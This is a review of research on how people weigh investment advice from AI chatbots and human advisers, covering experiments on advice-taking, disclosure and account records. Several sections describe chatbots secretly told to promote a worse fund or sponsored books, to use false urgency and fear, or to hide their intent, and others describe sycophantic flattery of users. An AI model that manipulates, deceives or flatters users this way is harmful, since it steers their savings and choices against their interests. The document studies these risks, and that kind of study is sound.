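The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes a study that found two reasons people underuse advice. They overrate their own judgement, and they struggle to apply what they know about an adviser's general quality to a particular case, so they may accept that the adviser usually knows better and still make an exception. Both problems persisted when the researchers told participants how good they and the adviser were. People lost most by underusing advice from the best advisers.

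People also fail to vary the weight they give advice when they should. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe naive advice-weighting, in which people average their own forecast with an algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they know something the algorithm does not. For example, a saver who needs cash for a new roof in spring has good reason to discount advice from a chatbot that never asked about it, but not to discount the chatbot's comparison of two funds' fees.

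Very different responses can produce the same average weight on advice. If the average is 0.4, everyone may have moved 40% of the way toward the advice, or four people in ten may have adopted it fully while six ignored it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues separate these cases in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, using more than 100,000 answers from 49 studies. People most often compromised and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but in some studies they declined it more often than they compromised.

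The method may reduce the weight participants give to advice, because they have to commit to a first answer. Someone who opens a chatbot with no plan has no such answer to stick to and may follow the advice more closely.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the experiments that made "algorithm aversion" a standard term. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts of outcomes such as business school students' performance. They chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. People who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

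One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes how users with this expectation treat any mistake as proof that the system is broken, but blame a person's mistake on circumstances. In 2018, Dietvorst and his co-authors reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

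Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Across a range of estimates and forecasts, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The preference was weaker among experts and when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. The weaker preference over one's own estimate explains part of the conflict, since Dietvorst's participants were often choosing between the model and themselves.

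Seeing an algorithm make errors does not reliably make people averse to its advice either. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tried to recreate this aversion by showing participants that an algorithm was good but imperfect. In both experiments, people still gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

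The newest meta-analysis, *A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), combined 468 effects from 95 articles with 82,751 participants and found that customers on average respond slightly less favourably when firms use AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) estimated an average effect of d = −0.21, which would place the typical response to AI at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies, so an average over two decades probably overstates how much people resist AI today.

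The average also combines situations where people prefer AI with others where they avoid it. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) sorts 163 studies by two questions: whether people think AI is more capable than humans at the task, and whether they think the task needs personal treatment. People preferred AI (d = 0.27) only when they thought it was more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50). According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, and humans for therapy and job interviews.

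By this rule, a saver should welcome a machine that finds the cheapest index fund but resist one that decides how much risk to take in retirement, because the second task depends on personal circumstances. The rule is less certain than it seems. The researchers found more appreciation for robots than for software, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots.

*When it really matters* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which people were less willing to use an algorithm for especially important decisions, even when it was visibly better than a human expert. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people rated AI and human advice equally when they were onlookers but preferred human advice when they had to act on it.

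People's preference for one adviser is also a poor predictor of whose advice they use. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 participants making forecasts gave nearly the same weight to advice from a personal AI (0.41) as to advice from a human expert (0.44). *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither kind of advice changed what people did when their choices had real payoffs.

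### Two AI portfolios for Korean employees

The Korean study by Choi, Kim and colleagues measured how much of an AI's recommendation ends up in a person's portfolio, rather than comparing machines with people. The 400 participants were employees aged 35 to 55 whose workplace pensions let them choose their investments. Each divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns and risk. A computer then simulated the portfolio's growth until the participant turned 60 and paid a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won, at most about 20 euros.

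After choosing their own portfolios, participants saw one that an AI system had built from the same table, and could then change theirs. Half saw an aggressive portfolio from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with 60% in high-risk products. The other half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o, with 20% in those products. Half of each group also read a short paragraph explaining the recommendation. Participants did not know which model had produced the portfolio they saw.

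Because the researchers assigned the two recommended portfolios at random, any systematic difference between the groups' final portfolios came from the advice. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios (95% confidence interval, 30% to 43%). The table gives the aggressive figure minus the cautious one for several portfolio features.

| Feature | Difference between the recommendations | Difference between final portfolios | Share passed through |
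|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return (points a year) | 3.1 | 1.2 | 39% |
| Volatility (points) | 6.3 | 2.1 | 34% |
| Money in high-risk products (points) | 40 | 13.7 | 34% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |
| Sharpe ratio | −0.07 | +0.01 | None detectable |

The Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a safe rate divided by volatility, measures how much return an investor gets for the risk taken. The advice changed how much risk participants took but had no detectable effect on their Sharpe ratios. However, the experiment was a weak test of whether AI advice can improve a portfolio. The two recommendations' Sharpe ratios differed by only 0.07, while those of participants' own first portfolios averaged about 0.48. The ranking of the two recommendations would have reversed if the products' returns had been modestly correlated. The experiment also had no group that revised its choices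 without advice.

Most participants (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved toward the recommendation they had seen. The average weight on advice was 0.51 among those who made changes and 0.41 among all participants. The median score for how directly people moved was 0.76, so the invented client who bought bonds behaved much like a typical participant. Participants responded to their own recommendation and not to the one they never saw, which rules out that they were simply having second thoughts.

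The written explanation had no detectable effect on pass-through, which was 41% with it and 32% without. The data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase of more than 20 percentage points, so an explanation could still matter. The explanations were also generic paragraphs, not tailored to the reader.

Overconfident participants followed the advice less closely. After the task, 27% of participants believed that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% were right. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much, but in other directions. Since the researchers asked about this belief after the decision, some participants may have adopted it to justify ignoring the advice.

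The experiment used models from spring 2024, which are now old, and everyone in a group saw the same fixed portfolio. A current chatbot that asks about a client's life and answers objections might be more persuasive. The finding most likely to last is that the choice of model affects risk. Two models given the same table recommended very different portfolios, and more than a third of that difference carried over into people's pension choices.

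### A banker with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested whether customers follow AI advice more closely when a person is involved in giving it. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans, and it predicted correctly 73% of the time whether a borrower would default. Then 27 bankers assessed loans, saw the model's risk ratings and made the final recommendations. The bankers changed some of the advice but did not make it more accurate.

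In autumn 2021 the researchers approached customers in two branches and analysed the choices of 130 of them. For each of ten loans, customers had 100 euros to invest or keep, and they decided first without advice and then with it. At least one customer in ten won a draw that paid out one of their decisions. Some customers learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group received the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker.

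Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to end up with the recommended decision when a banker worked with the AI than when the AI advised alone. For the four loans on which both groups saw identical advice, 79% followed it when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI advised alone. The gap was 21 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9 points for the others.

Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice just as much as those who heard about a banker and an AI together, so a belief that the two together give better advice than either alone probably doesn't explain why customers followed it. The researchers tested other explanations online with 87 participants, who all got the same advice and were told it was right about 70% of the time. Before learning who would advise them, participants estimated that bankers were right less than 70% of the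 time and AI about 70% of the time. They still followed the advice about 7 points more often when a banker was involved.

Emotional trust was the explanation that best fitted the results. Among people who were unsure of their decisions, those with a banker reported feeling more comfortable relying on their adviser, and people who reported more comfort followed the advice more. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself, since participants rated their trust after deciding and some may have reported trusting an adviser because they had just followed it.

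The customers with a banker earned more because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues warn that the same reassurance would lead people to follow poor advice. A bank could therefore make its AI more persuasive by having a banker sign off on the output, even if the banker's review doesn't improve it.

### A robo-adviser called Charles

In *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, Back, Morana and Spann (2023) tested whether a robo-adviser with human-like features reduces the disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Participants traded six invented assets over ten rounds. Each asset had a fixed chance of rising that participants did not know, so the best strategy was to hold whichever had risen most and sell the rest.

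The researchers measured the disposition effect as the share of available gains that a person sold minus the share of available losses. The first experiment, in a laboratory with 195 participants, compared people who had no adviser with people who could ask one called Charles, which had a picture, chatted in ordinary language and always recommended the best strategy. Participants without an adviser sold 20% of their gains and 14% of their losses, a disposition effect of 0.06. Those who could ask Charles sold 16% and 23%, an effect of −0.07, and most of the improvement came from selling more of their losses. They still fell far short of the best strategy, which would have produced an effect of about −0.45.

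The second experiment, with 407 people online, compared Charles with a plain version that had no name or picture and gave the same advice at the click of a button. When participants had to request advice, they asked Charles 3.1 times on average and used the button 5.5 times. Almost 30% never asked Charles, while 12.5% never used the button. The disposition effect was −0.05 with Charles and −0.11 with the button. When the advice arrived automatically every round, the difference between the two versions disappeared.

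Charles was therefore better than no adviser but probably worse than one consulted by clicking a button. Back and colleagues suggest that asking something human-like for help feels like admitting incompetence. Typing a question also takes more work than clicking. Back and colleagues argue against effort as the explanation because participants sent Charles about as many messages, counting small talk, as the other group made requests, but the experiment did not test the two explanations separately. The disposition effect was larger with Charles, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the two groups earned about the same.

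### Following too little and following too much

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice and over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice. The weight people place on advice cannot identify either error by itself, because a weight of 0.9 is appropriate only if the advice is correct. Researchers therefore need tasks with a known correct answer, which few portfolio choices have.

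In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those. A richer interface made them more likely to follow the advice but no better at telling when it was wrong. They followed correct advice 77% of the time, up from 68%, and rejected incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 44%.

Whether such a change helps depends on the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser is right 70% of the time, people gain 0.7 × 9.6 points from following more good advice and lose 0.3 × 8.4 points from following more bad advice, a net gain of about 4 points. If the adviser is right 40% of the time, they lose about 1 point. Involving a banker or sending advice unprompted probably works the same way, because neither helps people spot a bad recommendation. Letting people adjust the advice also increases its use, but it lets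 them correct mistakes they notice.

Over-reliance on automated advice is harder to reduce. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which access to wrong advice cut the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points and made people more confident. Rewarding accuracy did not reduce the drop in correct answers, so having their own money at stake may not protect investors either.

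People also look for the wrong signs of quality. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered quiz questions with AI help. Answers were more likely to be right when the explanation showed a good understanding of the question, but the teams trusted surface features such as quotations. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Asking clients for their own view before advising them could therefore backfire if the chatbot then echoes it.

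Accuracy information is the most promising remedy because it gives people a reason to follow good advisers more and bad ones less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) cites several experiments in which people relied more on systems they had been told or had seen were more accurate. But a record of how often an adviser was right can mislead investors. In *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions*, experienced participants who advised others tended to favor the option that did better most of the time, even when it was worse on average. For example, an adviser whose picks gain 1% nine times out of ten and lose 20% the tenth time is usually right but loses its clients money on average.

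## Experiments in which the adviser favours one option

In most experiments on whether people follow advice, nobody gained from what the participants chose. But a bank that runs a chatbot may earn more from one fund than another, and the bank writes the chatbot's instructions. Several teams have simulated this by instructing a chatbot to favour one option and counting how many people choose it.

### Two funds that track one index

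Greubel and colleagues conducted the cleanest test, a choice between two funds in which one is always dominated. They ran it online in April and May 2026 with 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom acted as investors. Each investor received 100 units of play money in each of six rounds, with 400 units worth £1, and chose one amount to put into an index fund every round. The rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. In each round the index had a 70% chance of rising by 30% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%.

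Investors saw the exact fees only after they had fixed the amount. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the balance at the end. Provider B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% at the end. Someone who invests x units a round finishes with

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × G

where G depends only on how the index moved. Because G is the same for both providers, the fees and the amount invested settle which one pays more.

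| Invested each round | Provider A | Provider B | Better fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 units | 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 | 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 | A |
| 100 units | 98 × 0.91 = 89.18 | 94 × 0.97 = 91.18 | B |

G is about 16.6 if the index rises in all six rounds and about 4.2 if it falls in all six. An investor who puts in 100 units a round therefore ends with more from B than from A in both cases, with 1,512 units rather than 1,479 in the best case and 385 rather than 376 in the worst.

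Provider A's advantage over Provider B on a purchase of x units is 0.91(x − 2) − 0.97(x − 6) = 4 − 0.06x, which reaches zero when x is about 66.7. Investors could only choose whole units, so A was better up to 66 and B was better from 67. A flat fee takes a larger share of small purchases, while a percentage fee takes the same share of any purchase.

This design let the researchers grade every choice without knowing the investor's attitude to risk. But choosing the wrong fund never cost anyone more than about 13 pence, so investors had little reason to work through the sums.

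### Promoting the better fund or the worse one

The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave it the investor's amount and both providers' fees, and told it to promote one provider, chosen at random. They gave it no arguments or tactics, and they did not tell investors about the instruction. When they asked the same model neutrally which provider was better, it was right for 99% of 1,000 random amounts, so its bad advice came from the instruction and not from poor arithmetic.

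Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The table shows how that share changed with each kind of adviser.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% | 53 |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% | 55 |
| Another participant | 80% | 49% | 31 |
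| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% | 44 |

Assuming the advice pushed nobody toward the other fund, the chatbot persuaded about 65% of the people who would otherwise have chosen the worse fund when it promoted the better one. When it promoted the worse fund, it persuaded about 46% of those who would otherwise have chosen the better one. So it corrected mistakes somewhat more easily than it caused them. But across the two versions, 61% of people chose the better fund, slightly fewer than without advice, so a chatbot that is equally likely to promote either fund does not improve choices on average.

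Unaided investors seem to have looked mainly at the final percentage. Provider B, which had the lower one, was the better choice only for those who invested 67 units or more. Of these investors, 88% chose it, but so did 72% of those who invested less. Greubel and colleagues suggest that people were following the familiar rule of picking the fund with the lowest management fee.

Small investors had the most to gain from good advice, which raised the share choosing the better fund from 28% to 74% with the chatbot and to 86% with the bank's version. Among large investors, that share fell from 88% to about 48% when either chatbot promoted the worse fund, even though they scored higher on financial literacy than small investors.

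Afterwards, investors could not easily tell good advice from bad. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the chatbot 4.08 when it had promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. A bank that relied on customer ratings to catch harmful advice would see only a small drop.

### Chatbots against human persuaders

Each lay human adviser earned £2.50 if the investor picked the provider the adviser was promoting. In the version with the bank's chatbot, another participant played the bank and earned the same bonus. Investors in both versions knew that someone's bonus depended on their choice. The gap between good and bad advice was 55 points with the bank's chatbot and 31 with the lay advisers, a statistically significant difference.

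The comparison with professionals is much less certain. Only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the professionals were members of an online panel who listed financial advice as their job. The difference between professionals and chatbots was not significant when the adviser promoted the worse fund, and was significant only at the 10% level when it promoted the better one. The professionals also had to persuade a stranger in a chat window, whereas a real adviser may have known a client for years.

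Greubel and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of the chatbot's advantage. Investors sent about as many messages to human advisers as to the chatbot, usually just one, and both kinds of adviser made clear recommendations at similar rates. The chatbot cited the fees in 91% of conversations and human advisers in 81%, but neither the choice of arguments nor the style of language explained the chatbot's advantage.

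The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a nine-point scale. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7, and controlling for these ratings reduced the chatbot's advantage from about 12 percentage points to 2. The same model wrote the chatbot's advice and graded it, which weakens this evidence. A model from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave similar results, but language models may tend to rate each other's writing highly. When Greubel and colleagues also controlled for features such as tone, 6 percentage points of the gap remained. People may have trusted the advice more because it came from an AI.

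At the German savings bank, by contrast, customers followed advice more readily when a banker was involved. The two results are compatible if people find a human adviser reassuring but a chatbot better at making a case. In the savings bank experiment only the source of the advice changed, whereas Greubel's human advisers had to come up with their own arguments.

The type of decision also affects how much influence advice has. Neither AI nor human advice changed behaviour in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, where participants decided how much of a possible £97 prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Most people probably know roughly how generous they want to be, but few have a view on whether a 2-unit charge plus 9% beats a 6-unit charge plus 3%, so an adviser has more room to influence the choice between charges.

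### Sponsored recommendations

Companies that sell advertising in their chatbots have a reason to make them favour some products over others. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this kind of promotion works with books rather than financial products. Their 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, browsed a real catalogue and chose one book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked one book in five as sponsored, at random, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

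| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot with orders to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

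Moving from a search page to a chat did not by itself significantly change the share of sponsored choices. Instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled that share, and this held for all five models that the researchers tried. The chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than the one that pushed them openly, but still far more than the search page did.

The accuracy figures count anyone who noticed no bias as zero, and most people noticed none. Only 22% of those who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any steering. Those who noticed it could usually name the promoted books.

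Participants could swap their book for 1 dollar. About as many kept it after persuasion as after an ordinary search, and when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who swapped was only about 5 percentage points higher. But Salvi and colleagues had picked the sponsored books at random, so a promoted book was on average no worse than any other. The fund that pays the highest commission is unlikely to have been chosen at random, and the buyer may not discover its cost for decades.

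### A hidden goal matters more than manipulative tactics

The most extensive experiment on AI manipulation is Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people, 3,309 of whom made an investment decision. In the investment task, British and American participants divided a hypothetical 1,000 pounds or dollars between a fund of the world's 500 largest companies and a fund of young technology firms. The first fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the second might gain or lose 25%. Indian participants chose between two similar funds.

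Participants split the money between the funds, learned more about them, and then split it again. Roughly a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others discussed the funds with a chatbot secretly instructed to promote one of them. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to use manipulative tactics such as false urgency and appeals to fear. They gave the other version only the goal of promoting the fund and told it not to deceive anyone.

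Among people who began by favouring the other fund, 35% switched after reading the cards, 62% after talking to the chatbot that had only a goal, and 65% after talking to the one with manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios. With the manipulative chatbot, 327 people switched and 175 did not, so the odds were 1.87 to 1. With the cards, 153 switched and 282 did not, so the odds were 0.54 to 1. The odds ratio is therefore 3.4, which is easy to misread because the share who switched was less than twice as high with the chatbot as with the cards.

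Participants could then stake a real bonus of about 1 pound or dollar on their chosen split. About 52% did so after the cards and 60% to 62% after a chat. The chat did not significantly change how many asked to talk to a professional adviser.

These figures do not show that manipulation works on investors, because nobody counted manipulative tactics in the investment conversations. The researchers counted them only in a separate part of the study about public policy, the one subject on which they had checked their automatic counting method. There, 30% of the chatbot's replies contained such a tactic when it was instructed to use them, and 9% when it was not. People may have switched funds because of ordinary arguments, or because talking held their attention better than cards did. Neither fund was a dominated option, so switching was not necessarily a mistake.

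An earlier experiment also found little extra effect from such tactics. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to rate options in hypothetical purchases or emotional dilemmas, discuss them with a chatbot and rate them again. Each purchase had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive product. According to the results section, people moved to a harmful option in 28% of purchases after talking to a neutral chatbot, 61% after talking to one with a hidden motive, and 60% when that chatbot also had a list of psychological tactics. The abstract gives 36% for the neutral chatbot and 62% for the one with a hidden motive, and the paper does not explain the difference.

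The neutral chatbot also left many people worse off, though about as many moved to the good option after talking to it. Most participants found the chatbots with hidden motives helpful. The sample was small and no real money was at stake, so the exact rates are a poor guide to real purchases. Still, Sabour and colleagues agree with Akbulut's team on the main point, and Greubel's chatbot also influenced participants without being given any tactics by the researchers. Anyone who audits an adviser by searching its replies for guilt trips and countdown clocks could therefore miss most of the influence, which comes from the adviser's goal.

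### Advisers that favour what the user already thinks

A chatbot can favour one option without any commercial motive, simply because the user prefers it. Researchers call this excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. An investor who wants to buy more of a cryptocurrency after a good year might therefore leave a chat wanting to buy even more.

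Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested that fear in an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, including dividing a portfolio and forecasting the stock market. Each participant made ten decisions. For each one, they reported which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI or did not, and then decided. If the chatbot only reinforced people's views, those who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart than without it.

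The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the side the user leaned towards than against it. Yet the chat brought users on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the sides to move apart. On questions with a right answer, the chat also made users slightly more accurate.

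A second version of the chatbot, instructed to be even more sycophantic, brought people's views together less than the first version did, but did not push them further apart than having no chat. Users found it less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann think that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. People who rarely use AI converged less, which fits this account because they may not know how much to discount.

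Convergence is clearly good only when one answer is right for everyone. A cautious 60-year-old and a risk-tolerant 25-year-old have reason to hold different portfolios, and advice that moves both towards the middle could leave both worse off. The experiment cannot show which portfolio changes were improvements.

The result conflicts less than it seems with the more alarming findings of Cheng and colleagues. They studied quarrels between people and compared sycophantic replies with replies from an AI built to be less agreeable, so their experiments do not show how users would have behaved without AI. Financial questions also involve more facts that can weigh against the user's choice. A chatbot that flatters a saver's judgement may still mention that their chosen fund charges 1.5% a year.

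### What users learn from a disclosure

The usual remedy for a biased adviser is to make it disclose the bias. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but the evidence that this reduces a chatbot's influence is weak. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in Cheng's experiments, people who learned that a reply came from an AI were swayed as much as those who believed a human had written it.

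*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most informative test. Its 1,500 British participants discussed one of 60 political issues with a chatbot that argued for a fixed position. One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label before and during the chat explaining that they were talking to an AI. A third saw the label together with the position the chatbot would argue for, the main part of its actual instructions, and a note that it was instructed to hide its purpose. All three groups used the same chatbot.

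The chat moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label alone. The data rule out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label made little difference because almost everyone, including at least 98% of those who saw no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. Revealing the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. Participants who saw the instructions also thought of more counterarguments and had a lower opinion of the campaign behind the chatbot.

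In the fund experiment, presenting the chatbot as the bank's and disclosing the bonus had no detectable effect. The gap between good and bad advice was 53 points without the disclosure and 55 with it. The margin of error on that difference is roughly nine points, so the disclosure could have had a modest protective effect, but not one that halved the chatbot's influence.

### Does it help to name the favoured option?

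Investors in the fund experiment knew that the bank might profit, but not how much or from which fund. Participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study knew exactly what the chatbot was meant to make them believe. This difference suggests that a warning works if it tells people which option or belief the adviser favours. Salvi's study tests this idea because its labels marked each promoted book.

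| Experiment | What users learned | Did they know which option the adviser favoured? | Influence without the disclosure | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues | The bank's bonus depends on their choice | No | 53-point gap | 55-point gap |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, label only | The adviser is an AI | No | 12.6-point shift | 13.1-point shift |
| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot will promote products, which carry a label | Yes | 61.2% chose a sponsored book | 55.5% |
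| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, full disclosure | The position, the instructions and the order to hide them | Yes | 12.6-point shift | 6.3-point shift |

The rule fails for the books, where the labels lowered sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 points, but the chatbot had raised sponsored choices about 41 points above chance, so even that drop would remove less than a third of its influence. Naming the favoured option may be necessary for a disclosure to work, but it is not enough.

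Other differences may explain why full disclosure worked on political opinions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed several facts at once and acknowledge that they cannot tell which mattered. Disclosing the order to hide the chatbot's purpose may have accounted for most of the effect, because it revealed an intent to deceive, while a "Sponsored" label is familiar from shopping sites. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, also argue that disclosure looks most effective in older experiments when researchers make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, which no bank will volunteer.

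People who distrust the advice also need another basis for deciding. The political participants had given their opinion before the chat and could keep it. Someone choosing between two fee schedules has no earlier answer, and cannot tell whether provider A is cheaper just from learning that the bank prefers B.

Even a disclosure that works does some harm, because people cannot discount only the bad advice. Suppose a better notice halved the influence of the bank's chatbot in the fund experiment. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one would rise from 35% to about 49%. When it promoted the better fund, that share would fall from 90% to about 77%. The notice would help investors overall only if the chatbot promoted the better fund less than about half the time. Greubel and colleagues therefore want firms to screen out dominated recommendations, which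 would remove the bad advice without weakening the good.

The halving found in political conversations is encouraging, but no one has yet run the experiment that would settle the question for finance. It would repeat the choice between the two funds, telling some investors which fund earns the bank its bonus and showing others the chatbot's full instructions.

### When human advisers disclose a conflict

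Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had participants guess the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had better information. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people guessing did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure left the advisers richer and the people they advised poorer.

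There are two likely reasons why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, call one strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect clients to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel freer to mislead once they have issued a warning. A smaller group of advisers toned their advice down after disclosing. A chatbot with fixed instructions does not change its advice for either reason, but the company that writes those instructions can, and could make its chatbot pushier once the law requires a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment excluded that response by keeping the chatbot the same.

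Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice games, and some earned a prize if the client chose the game that was worth less than half as much as the other. Of the clients advised to choose the worse game, 52% did so when the adviser hid the conflict of interest and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Clients who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward refusing it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict, when clients decided in private or when they had time to think.

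People who use a chatbot usually decide in private, and few would worry about insulting it. This probably removes much of the pressure to follow its advice, although none of the chatbot experiments measured it. That pressure could return when a banker sits beside the customer and presents the chatbot's recommendation.

Competition may protect clients in some ways that disclosure cannot. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect, and argue that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But reputation protects clients only if they eventually discover that the advice was bad, and a saver who pays an extra 0.4% a year for two decades may never find out.

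Loewenstein and colleagues found that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they also had advice from someone without a conflict, but only if they saw both at the same time, knew which adviser was conflicted, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A saver can now put a bank's recommendation to an independent chatbot within seconds, which meets the timing condition. But it is still hard to tell that the bank's advice is clearly biased when, as with the two funds, both sides can cite a fee that favours their choice.

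## What account records show after people adopt automated advice

Most of the experiments last a single sitting and involve small stakes. Account records from banks and brokers show what people do with their own savings over months or years, including whether they sign up for advice and whether they still follow it when prices fall.

The main weakness of these records is that people choose whether to adopt an adviser. Someone who resolves to take their finances seriously may open a robo-adviser account and sell neglected shares. The records would show a better portfolio after adoption, although the resolution caused both the adoption and the sale.

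### Who signs up

People who adopt automated advice can already be better or worse investors than those who don't. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) compared 11,265 clients of an Indian brokerage who used a new portfolio tool with about 254,000 who traded but never used it. The two groups were similar in age and sex, but users had about 2.5 times as much money in their accounts and traded more. Users' purchases trailed the market by 0.86% over the following month, compared with 1.22% for non-users.

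*Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior* (Loos, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that clients of a German retail bank who later joined a robo-adviser had invested less than other clients, spread their money less widely and held fewer index funds. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore overstate the tool's benefits in India and understate them in Germany.

Researchers usually compare each client's records before and after adoption, which removes the effect of lasting differences between clients, such as education. It does not remove the effect of a change of mind that happens at the same time as signing up. For example, a client may join a robo-adviser because they have just decided to take more risk.

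A random offer would solve this problem. The German bank advertised its robo-adviser to more than 106,000 clients and left out about 7,000 others at random. Loos and colleagues propose to use this to estimate the effect on people who join because of the advertising:

effect on joiners = (average outcome of contacted clients − average outcome of the rest) / (share of contacted clients who joined − share of the rest who joined)

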